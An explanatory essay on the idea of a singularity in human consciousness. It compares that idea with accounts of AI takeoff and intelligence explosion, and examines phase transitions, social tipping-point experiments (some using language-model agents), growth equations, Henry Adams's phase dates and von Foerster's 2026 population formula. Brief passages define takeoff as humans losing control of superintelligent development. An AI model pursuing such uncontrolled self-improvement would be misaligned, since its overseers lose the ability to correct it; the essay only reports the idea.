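# The singularity as a change in human consciousness: the arguments, the evidence and the comparison with technical accounts of AI takeoff

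## What the view says, and which singularity it is about

The technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which technological change transforms human life so deeply that present expectations about the future fail. Most authors think artificial intelligence would bring it about, through a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, including the design of machines. A more mixed group expects the decisive change to happen in people themselves, in how they think, experience and live together. This group has not formed a school, and "the changing-consciousness view" is only a descriptive label for a family of religious, evolutionary, cybernetic and sociological positions. Both groups can cite the same sentence from 1958 in support.

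The word "singularity" in this sense comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

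Ulam mentions both accelerating technology and a change in how people live there, but he does not say which drives the other, and he does not mention thinking machines. Just before the singularity sentence, he quotes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, that people's interests may shift, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". It is unclear whether the two remarks come from the same conversation. In the singularity sentence, Ulam also reports a talk without using quotation marks, so the wording may owe as much to him as to von Neumann. The same words already appear in his first draft, which he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

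Later writers have often kept only the technological half of the remark. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, prints it with an ellipsis in place of "changes in the mode of human life". In slides for a talk, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) similarly summarised Ulam's tribute as the notion that technical progress may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid. Other writers still include the human half. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a definition that Danaylov also reprints, expects change so fast and deep that it will transform even "the concepts that we rely on to give meaning to our lives". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reads von Neumann as having linked a technological break to a social one, but thinks the link need not hold.

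### How the idea became one about machines

Speculation about machines that improve themselves is older than the word "singularity". Danaylov starts his list in 1847 with R. Thornton, a periodical editor who heard of a new mechanical calculator and wondered whether such machines might one day think of a way to fix their own defects.

The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) turned the idea into an argument. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. At that stage, he expected an "explosive development in science".

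Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good only implied, that this step repeats. A first AI system builds a second, which builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI systems.

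Vinge used the word "singularity" for this in a 1983 magazine essay, though Good never did. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces present-day warnings of human extinction back to that essay.

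Ten years later, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence in *Technological Singularity*, but said von Neumann appeared to have "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without minds greater than human ones, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

This tied the singularity to superior intelligence, though not to machines alone. Vinge listed four ways to get there:

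- computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks might do so together with their users;
- the link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Human beings are part of the greater mind in all but the first. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI.

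Vinge explained in his slides that he used the word "singularity" as an analogy. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, though nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. A stricter mathematical sense is the finite-time singularity, in which a growth formula gives an infinite value at a definite date. Ord uses the word only in that sense and remarks that futurists have borrowed it for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone".

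### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

Good's intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing cycle in which machines design better machines. "Recursive self-improvement" is a broader term. As Ord uses it, it includes cases where people still do nearly all the research and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so self-improvement can happen without an explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, by whatever mechanism, and it is called fast or slow according to its length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Vinge used only two grades, a soft takeoff of years and a hard one of perhaps less than 100 hours, so his "soft" is Bostrom's "moderate". Neither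 scale measures how much society has changed. The same review notes that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories while spreading slowly through the wider economy.

This is now the prevailing usage around the AI companies. A philosophical survey, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines the singularity as the sharp turn that follows when human-level AI systems build superintelligent ones and humans lose control of development. In February 2025 Elon Musk said the world was on the singularity's event horizon, the point of no return around a black hole. In June OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said we had already passed it and that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* interprets both men as referring to AI that can improve itself without help. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026),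 laboratories and investors increasingly organise around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is beginning to close.

### Nine meanings of one word

The machine sense is one of several. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, and authors often mix them. Vinge's 1993 essay alone contains several.

1. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil uses the word this way.
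2. Self-improving technology: better tools of any sort speed up the making of still better tools.
3. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as in Good.
4. Emergence of superintelligence: technology produces something smarter than human beings, whatever the route.
5. Prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so superior, that people today cannot foresee what follows. Sandberg credits Vinge here.
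6. Phase transition: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation.
7. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently.
8. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment at which it stops accelerating and begins to slow.
9. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time. Few people, if any, find this plausible, Sandberg notes.

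His three main groups of definitions are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion (together with the superintelligence it leads to). According to Danaylov, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the same three groups in 2007 and argued that many of the definitions contradict one another.

The meaning closest to the changing-consciousness view is a phase transition, which is in neither shortlist. The term comes from physics. Water stays liquid as it gradually cools, until at a certain temperature it freezes and its molecules rearrange. Sandberg credits the idea of a singularity of this kind to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human thought to converge, and to the cyberneticians Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, who wrote about people and machines combining into larger systems.

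Sandberg puts three rather different possibilities under this heading. The first is that posthuman beings or artificial intelligences might succeed humanity. The second is that evolution might go through one of its bursts after a long standstill, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium. The third is a metasystem transition, Turchin's term for separate systems becoming parts of a larger one with its own level of control. The models for this third possibility come from biology, where single cells became many-celled bodies and individual animals formed societies. The parts keep their differences but often come to depend on the whole. Control starts as little more than coordination and grows more effective as the parts specialise.

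So the sixth meaning is wider than the changing-consciousness view. Machines replacing people would be a phase transition in Sandberg's sense, even if no human mind had changed. The sixth meaning also allows for a singularity that no single superior intellect has to cause, because a metasystem transition changes how the parts fit together and can do so without any part becoming more intelligent.

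Sandberg adds some distinctions that apply across the list. A singularity may be local, when one entity or a small group pulls ahead of everyone else, or global, when the whole economy advances. It may happen at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. Authors also differ on whether the important thing is an event that the world passes or the long process around it. An AI that redesigned itself in one laboratory over a weekend would be local, fast and an event. Changing-consciousness writers usually mean a global change at the pace of lives or of history, and they switch easily between describing it as an event and as a process.

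### The view as four claims

In *Singularia (Part 3)*, the poet and mystic James Harvey (2010) describes a possible "singularity in human consciousness", which he sees in the exponential growth of data, information and interconnection. He compares humanity to a caterpillar in its cocoon, and the coming change to the Cambrian explosion, when new kinds of animal appeared in a geologically short time. He calls technology "an interim step and not the goal", and considers the technological singularity that AI writers describe an illusion.

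Harvey runs together four claims that are worth pulling apart:

1. Acceleration: change speeds up, and the speeding up leads towards a threshold.
2. Influence: technology alters human minds.
3. Abruptness: the alteration is sudden, and it is a change in kind.
4. Primacy: this alteration is the main event, and the building of a superintelligent machine is not.

Others arrive at some version of the view from different fields. Religious and spiritual writers, of whom Teilhard is the best known, expect humanity to awaken or unite. Cyberneticians, who study control and communication in living things and machines, expect people and computers to link up into one larger system. Jedlička, arguing from sociology, holds that merely expecting a technological singularity could cause a break in social life, before any technical threshold is reached or even if none ever is. Some AI researchers reject the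 idea of a lone superior mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning humans.

Few of these people need all four claims, because an argument for one gives little support to the others. For example, Vinge's glut of riches that nobody properly absorbs can illustrate acceleration without influence, with inventions arriving faster and faster while people remain much as they were.

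Influence without abruptness is even easier to imagine. Someone may believe that writing, or the smartphone, has changed how people remember and attend to things, but that it did so gradually, with no date on which one kind of mind replaced another. Abruptness does require influence, because a sudden change in minds is still a change, but influence doesn't require abruptness.

Abruptness does not require acceleration either. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Because the range of human ability is narrow, machines cross it quickly, and observers who had noticed little progress below that range see a sudden jump. The model is about machines, but other steady changes can also have abrupt effects, as when water cooled at a constant rate freezes.

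That leaves primacy, which a person can deny after granting the other three. Vinge comes close to this position. He expected that as the singularity approached, automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. He classed these large changes in human life as symptoms of something else. He and Harvey disagree about how much a change in people matters compared with the arrival of a mind greater than theirs. Measurements of human thought alone could not settle that, because the answer also depends on what the machines turn out to do and on what a person thinks matters.

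Some positions fall in between. Jedlička concludes that the most consequential disruptions may come from the social response to AI as well as from AI itself, but does not claim that the social response matters more. Evans and colleagues treat social organisation as central, but they expect most of the minds in the new society to be non-biological, so their singularity could be thoroughly social without being mainly a change in human consciousness.

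## What a phase change in human consciousness would be

Whether a new form of society would count as a change in human consciousness depends on what "consciousness" means, and this literature uses the word in at least five senses. *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (Laetus in Praesens, 2009), a web essay that collects varieties of singularity, illustrates the range. One is the "subjective Singularity" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in 2003, in which technologies such as virtual reality and genetic engineering drastically alter what it is like to be human. Another is "planetary consciousness", which for some writers means recognising that humankind and the earth depend on each other. A person could come to recognise this by reading a newspaper, without much else about their mind changing.

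### Five things that could change

Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, the fact that there is something it is like to be the subject. Goertzel's proposal is about this kind of consciousness. What people experience changes whenever they look at something different, so a change in phenomenal consciousness has to mean that people become capable of a new kind of experience, or lose an old one. It is the hardest of the five to observe, because everyone except the subject has only reports and behaviour as evidence. Good evidence would combine them. For example, people with an implant might be able to tell magnetised objects from ordinary ones, and say that they felt a difference they had never felt before. Both would be needed, because people could sort the objects without feeling anything, and might report a new feeling only because they had learned new words.

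A person's sense of self is their idea of where they end and other people begin, which thoughts and actions are theirs, and what makes them the same person they were ten years ago. Researchers would look for a change by repeatedly asking people the same questions about how they see themselves, and by watching what they defend as their own. Someone who takes an insult to their guild personally draws the boundary of the self more widely than someone who doesn't.

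Habits of attention and reasoning cover what people notice, how long they stay with a task and how they work through an unfamiliar problem. Psychologists can test these habits and compare scores. But people who use search engines every day get better at using them, so a fair test includes tasks that the technology does not train.

Surveys can track people's values (what they think matters) and world view (how they believe the world works), but choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence because it is easy to give an answer. Public behaviour can also misrepresent people's values. Pizziol and Tavoni, in *From niches to norms*, a review of research on sudden social change, describe "pluralistic ignorance", in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they wrongly believe that most others accept it.

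Pluralistic ignorance is also a lack of shared awareness in a population. People share awareness of something when they all know it and each knows that the others do. If a million people each notice privately that a minister is lying, they may do nothing. If the lie is broadcast live, each can count on many others having seen it, and they can act together. A survey of shared awareness has to ask people both what they believe and what they think everyone else believes. Shared awareness in this sense does not require the group to have experiences of its own, which is a separate and much stronger claim.

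### A society that learns to read

If the share of people in a society who can read rises from one in twenty to nineteen in twenty over thirty years, people's habits of attention must have changed to some extent, because reading is itself a habit of attention. Readers sit still, follow a line of small marks and ignore the room. Only research on literacy can show whether they also reason differently about things unrelated to texts.

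Shared awareness has probably grown too, but literacy alone cannot increase it. If everyone can read but nobody distributes a newspaper, people gain few new things in common. Literacy might change people's values or reinforce them. A government that teaches the whole country to read from a single approved book, for example, may strengthen the old values.

The evidence on the sense of self would be one-sided. Historians could look for a more private idea of the self in the letters and diaries of new readers who also write, but these readers' illiterate grandparents left no diaries to compare. Phenomenal consciousness changes in a narrow way. A practised reader can hardly look at a familiar word and see only shapes, so looking at a page has become a new experience. Away from the page, the reader's experience may be unchanged, and the grandparents were no less conscious than their grandchildren.

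How sudden this change was depends on whether one looks at individuals or at the population. If the schools teach only children, the literacy rate rises as old people die and young ones replace them. The society's habits then change completely within a few decades, though hardly any adult has changed theirs. So a claim that human consciousness is about to change suddenly needs to specify whether individuals will change within their own lives or only the population average will change as new people replace old ones.

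### Gradual causes and sudden effects

A phase change is an abrupt change in how a system is organised, which occurs when a gradually changing condition passes a critical value. Physicists call the condition the control parameter and the measure of organisation the order parameter. When water freezes, the control parameter is temperature, the critical value is 0 °C at ordinary pressure, and the order parameter is a measure of how regularly the molecules are arranged.

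In an abrupt transition, which physicists call first-order, the order parameter jumps from one value to another. In a continuous transition, it stays at zero until the condition reaches its critical value, then grows without a jump. Many abrupt transitions also show hysteresis, which means that the change reverses at a different point from the one where it happened. Very clean water can stay liquid several degrees below 0 °C, but once it freezes, the ice does not melt until it warms to 0 °C.

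Social scientists use "tipping point" in a similar sense. In Milkoreit's definition, which Pizziol and Tavoni adopt, small quantitative changes trigger a process driven by feedback within the system, which ends up in a qualitatively different state, often permanently. A sudden change with a sudden cause does not qualify. One example in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* is handshaking, an age-old norm that suddenly became inappropriate after the COVID-19 outbreak, when circumstances had also changed quickly.

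### A network that suddenly connects

A random network is the simplest worked example involving people. In *A tutorial on networks in social systems*, Brooks (2023) starts with n people and links each pair independently with the same probability p, so the average number of links per person is c = p(n − 1). Two people are in the same connected group if a chain of links leads from one to the other. The question is whether any group is large enough to hold a fixed share of the population however large n becomes.

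Let S be that share, and let u = 1 − S be the chance that a random person is outside the group. This person stays outside only if every one of the n − 1 other people fails to connect them to it. Any one of the others fails if there is no link (probability 1 − p), or if there is a link but the other person is outside as well (probability pu). So

u = (1 − p + pu)^(n − 1).

For a large population the right-hand side comes very close to e^(−c(1 − u)), and writing S for 1 − u gives

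S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. To look for another solution, Brooks draws the line y = S and the curve y = 1 − e^(−cS). Both start at zero. The line has slope 1, while the curve starts with slope c and then flattens. If c is below 1, the curve stays below the line for all positive S, so there is no other solution. If c is above 1, the curve first rises above the line and then crosses it as it flattens. The value of S at the crossing is the size of the large group.

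| Average links per person (c) | Share of people in the largest connected group (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 |

In a population of a million, raising the average from 0.9 to 1.1 links per person takes 100,000 extra links, or one for every ten people. The largest connected group grows from a negligible share of the population to about 176,000 people.

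S is the order parameter, and c is the control parameter. *Introduction to graphs* points out that the average number of links plays the role that temperature or pressure plays in physics. *The structure and function of complex networks* classes the transition as continuous. S begins to climb at c = 1, at first by about 0.02 for every 0.01 added to c, rather than jumping. There is no hysteresis, since S depends on c alone. Removing links at random would therefore break up the large group at the same value of c at which it formed.

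Such an example would appeal to people who expect humanity to link up into one larger system, because a scattered population starts to become one connected body at a definite point, even though links accumulate steadily and nobody does anything unusual. But S only measures who can reach whom, not what people send along the links or what they make of it. The threshold is also very low. Real acquaintance is not random, but Brooks notes that the largest connected group in many social networks holds more than 90% of the members, so if this transition were the singularity, it would already have happened.

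### Why an exponential curve has no threshold

The mystic Harvey saw his singularity in exponential growth, but an exponential curve on its own contains nothing like c = 1. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years. On a chart of twenty years the curve looks flat for a long while and then turns sharply upwards near the right-hand edge. Yet a chart of the twenty years that ended a decade earlier has exactly the same bend near its own right-hand edge, if its vertical axis covers a range 32 times smaller. In symbols, e^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), so moving along the curve by a time s does the same as multiplying its height by a constant. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same number, the bend disappears and the curve becomes a straight line. (Growth towards a finite-time singularity is another matter.)

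Exponential growth can still carry a quantity past a threshold set by something else. If the average number of links per person grew exponentially from a small start, it would pass 1 on some particular day, but that threshold is a property of the network. Laetus in Praesens describes a "cognitive singularity" of this kind, the moment when the information that matters directly to survival exceeds what any human mind or group of minds can process. Only the processing limit makes this a definite moment, so someone would have to measure that limit.

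### Tipping points in the laboratory

Experiments have found thresholds in group behaviour. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people over the web and randomly assigned them to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired members at random, showed both partners a picture of a face and asked them to enter a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and didn't know the size of their group. Every group quickly settled on one name.

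The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name. Centola and colleagues explain in their supplement that they set the number of confederates in advance and that any member of a group could meet any other. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players had adopted the new one by the final round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate made the difference.

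Ten groups is a small sample, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. Each minority also stayed the same size throughout, so the threshold comes from comparing groups rather than watching a minority grow within one. But Centola and colleagues also support the figure with a model in which players remember roughly their last ten encounters and choose the name most likely to pay. The model correctly predicted 80% of the players' choices and gives a threshold of 24.3% for large populations. The threshold falls when players have shorter memories, and Centola and colleagues caution that 25% is not a universal value.

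*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reports a lower figure, about 10%, from a simulation without human subjects. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it. A committed minority always voices A and never changes, while everyone else starts with B. As the committed share rises towards 10%, the share of agents who hold only B falls gradually to about 65%, then drops abruptly to zero. Xie and colleagues use this share as the order parameter and call the transition first-order. Even below the threshold, chance would eventually lead everyone in a finite population to adopt A, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size,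 compared with logarithmically above the threshold.

The hysteresis in this model is extreme. Once everyone holds A, that state is stable whatever the size of the committed minority, so B would not return even if every committed agent gave up their commitment. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) analyses a related model and leaves open whether the transition becomes reversible when a second committed minority pushes the other way.

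Centola and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not support the 10% figure. One likely reason is that agents in the model can change their minds without penalty, whereas the players lost money every time they tried an unpopular name. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer by Andrea Baronchelli, who also worked on the experiment, gives a range of 10% to 40% for models in which agents differ in how committed they are.

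*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) came closer to the physicist's set-up by letting preferences in its laboratory societies shift gradually. Participants had to weigh the gain from breaking a norm against the cost of standing out. A threshold model, in which each person's willingness to break the norm depends on how many others have already done so, correctly predicted tipping and norm change in 96% of the societies.

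In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with language models as the players. Most groups had 24 copies of one model. The names were letters of the alphabet, each copy had a record of its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a group. The copies still converged on a single letter. Committed agents could overturn it, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter they had to displace. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), populations above a certain size always settled on the same word if they settled at all. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

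Ashery and colleagues rightly do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that found language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations. The experiment by Ashery and colleagues is still informative about how little a tipping point requires.

### Conventions and minds

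The players who switched names for a face did not need a change of consciousness in any of the five senses. They learned that a different name was now rewarded. Even their shared awareness hardly grew, since each of them saw only one partner at a time and could not know what the whole group was doing. The language models showed the same kind of threshold. Ashery and colleagues explained it using only the agents' records of past rounds and their tendency to repeat what had worked, without referring to experience, a self or values.

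Threshold models give another reason to be cautious about inferring a change in people's minds from a change in their collective behaviour. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one person in a crowd of a hundred will riot whatever the rest do, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. All hundred end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first one riots. The two crowds behave very differently even though their attitudes are almost identical.

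Minds can also change long before behaviour does. Andreoni and colleagues note in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that it is hard to know whether a society's norms reflect its attitudes or lag behind them, and such a lag is another case of hysteresis. When participants in their experiment could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, which kept harmful norms in place. If a norm of this kind collapses within a year, that may be because people found out that year what others had thought for a decade. Shared awareness would then have changed suddenly, after values had changed slowly.

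Values may also be harder to tip than names. Centola and colleagues note that emotional attachment to an established behaviour can make people resist change, which their game left out. Adding a bias towards the old convention to their model raised the threshold only slightly, however. Pizziol and Tavoni describe an online experiment around the 2020 US elections in which political labels undermined tipping by making people value the status quo more and the alternative less.

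### Three things to name

Anyone who claims that human consciousness is going through a phase change, or soon will, should be able to name three things:

1. The order parameter: what is changing, in which of the five senses, and by what measure.
2. The control parameter: the condition that changes gradually and drives the change.
3. The sign of abruptness: an observation that a merely gradual change would not produce.

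One sign of abruptness is a bend at a definite value of the control parameter, like the one at c = 1, that stays in place when someone redraws the chart's axes. A steep line alone is not a sign. Another sign is a split into two separate states with few cases between them. Near the threshold, for example, the simulated populations of Xie and colleagues cluster around either the old mixture of opinions or full agreement on A. Hysteresis, in which people stay changed after the condition returns to its old value, would also be a sign.

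Goertzel's subjective singularity has an order parameter, the share of people whose experience technology has drastically altered, although it would be hard to measure. His list of technologies suggests a control parameter, perhaps how cheap or widespread they are. But his definition doesn't require an abrupt change. He sets the threshold at "a moderately large percentage of humans", and a share that rose by one point a year could pass it without any sudden change at that point. The singularity would be a phase change if each person's alteration made the next person's more likely, so that beyond some definite share the rest followed without further outside influence.

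## Does accelerating change lead to a breaking point?

The claim that history is accelerating towards a threshold also relies on this kind of feedback, in which past change speeds up future change. The writer Peter Russell, for example, bases his case for a coming human awakening on acceleration. Others have calculated dates from it, several of which have passed.

### The growth equation

One short equation covers most of what such forecasts assume:

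X′ = gX^φ

X is whatever grows (population, knowledge, economic output), X′ is its rate of growth at a given moment, g is a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly X feeds back into its own growth. If φ is below 1, X keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1 the growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter and X becomes infinite at a definite date. To derive this last case, divide both sides by X^φ and integrate from a starting value X₀ at time 0:

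X^(1 − φ) = X₀^(1 − φ) − (φ − 1)gt

X becomes infinite at t = X₀^(1 − φ) / ((φ − 1)g)

The second line follows from the first. Because 1 − φ is negative, the left-hand side of the first line is one divided by a power of X, which can only be zero if X is infinite. The right-hand side falls steadily to zero at the date given, so X becomes infinite on that date.

With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and X becomes infinite after about 1,500 years. So any φ above 1 gives a finite date, though it may be remote.

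Sandberg describes an argument from economics that only φ = 1 is plausible for knowledge. A higher value would mean infinite knowledge in finite time, and a lower one would mean that knowledge started from nothing at a specific date in the past. He replies that a model of such a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. This seems right, because a formula that describes two thousand years well can still fail in the next fifty.

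Kurzweil doubted that φ could be above 1. In his own model the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but knowledge stays finite at every date. Sandberg points out that this depends on Kurzweil's assumption that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, knowledge would again become infinite in finite time. Growth at the rate X(1 + (log X)²) also becomes infinite in finite time, while growth at the rate X(1 + log X) does not, and it is hard to imagine historical data good enough to tell the two apart.

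### Henry Adams and the phases of thought

The American historian Henry Adams used a different method to produce dates in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He wrote it in 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in Henry's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

Adams proposed treating human thought as a substance that passes from one phase to another, like those the chemist Willard Gibbs had studied. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull that nature's forces exert on the human mind, and temperature with acceleration. A change in the direction of thought would mark a new phase. He believed only one such change was undisputed, the one between 1500 and 1700, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes broke with the thought of the Church. The Church acknowledged the break by condemning Galileo in 1633.

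Adams dated the phases by assuming a "law of squares", in which each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The religious phase before it would then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. An electric phase would follow for √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams also considered a mechanical phase that lasted until 2000. In that case, the electric phase would last 20 years and the ethereal phase about four and a half, ending around 2025.

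Adams was vague about what would happen next. Thought might subside into "an ocean of potential thought, or mere consciousness", followed by a long stationary period. Or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water to vapour. In both cases thought itself changes phase, so his account is an early and unusually explicit statement of something like the changing-consciousness view.

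Adams's date depends on the unit of time he chose. Three hundred years is 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, and 60 months is five years. Another square root gives about eight months, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. In decades, the same rule gives 1978. He got 1921 because he counted in years, and nothing about thought depends on the length of a year. Gibbs's phase rule doesn't justify using years either. It gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while certain phases coexist, and it has nothing to do with how long a phase lasts.

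Adams's evidence for acceleration is also weaker than his conclusion. He estimated that the force at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. That is fast, but if the doublings were evenly spaced, the growth was exponential, which doesn't reach a limit at any particular date. Physicists did change how they thought in the following decades, though this included giving up the ether.

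Adams may not have meant any of this literally. He offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing", although Brooks insisted that Adams never trifled with serious subjects. Burich, in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, says most historians have followed William Jordy, who in 1952 accused Adams of distorting science out of an irrational need for a simple scheme. A few think Adams was deliberately carrying mechanical determinism to an absurd conclusion. Burich, who deals mainly with a companion essay of 1910, shows that Adams had read widely in the physics of his day and argues that he used it to attack his colleagues' faith in steady progress.

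### A date fitted to population

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast that at least started from data. They collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. When fruit flies crowd a jar, they compete and their numbers level off. People, the three argued, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population gets better at keeping its members alive and grows faster still. The curve that fitted best was

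N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the growth equation with φ at about 2, and it missed the estimates by roughly 7% on average. N becomes infinite 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is 13 November, a Friday.

The forecast date had a statistical uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was chosen for effect. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) says von Foerster picked it partly because it was his birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), published when the forecast came out, said he did not really expect the human race to breed itself to infinity and was using the equation to get attention.

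A model by the historian Andrey Korotayev, which Sandberg summarises, gives a plausible reason why φ might be about 2. In the model, population grows towards the number that current technology can feed, and technology improves in proportion both to its present level T and to the number of potential inventors, which is the population N. If population stays close to the limit set by technology, N is proportional to T. Technology grows at the rate cNT, where c is a constant, so population grows at the rate cN², which is the growth equation with φ = 2. This result requires both population and technology to grow, because a fixed population would improve its technology only exponentially, and a growing population with fixed technology would level off. The economist Michael Kremer tested a similar model and found that over most of history the population's percentage growth rate had been proportional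 to its size.

The table compares the population given by the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year. The actual figures come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) and Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
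|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | about 8.3 |

For thirty years after von Foerster's paper appeared, the real population was higher than its formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still higher at the half-way point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says that it fell below the prediction around 1993, and that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula had been more accurate than most demographers.

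Yet the acceleration had stopped long before the crossing. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, while Johansen and Sornette date the peak to 1970, at 2.1% a year. The population total alone would not have shown this. By 1993, matching the formula would have required growth of about 3% a year, twice the world average between 1987 and 1999. By 2022 it would have required 23%, which is biologically impossible for humans.

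### Why population left the curve

Population growth stopped accelerating because gains in child survival have a limit and families began having fewer children, not because of biology, famine or a lack of space. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had grown because better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs helped more children survive, not because people were having more of them. This can happen only once, since death rates cannot fall below zero, and families tend to have fewer children when most of them live. Contraception, education and paid work gave women more say in how many children they had, and families who moved to cities no longer needed children to work the land.

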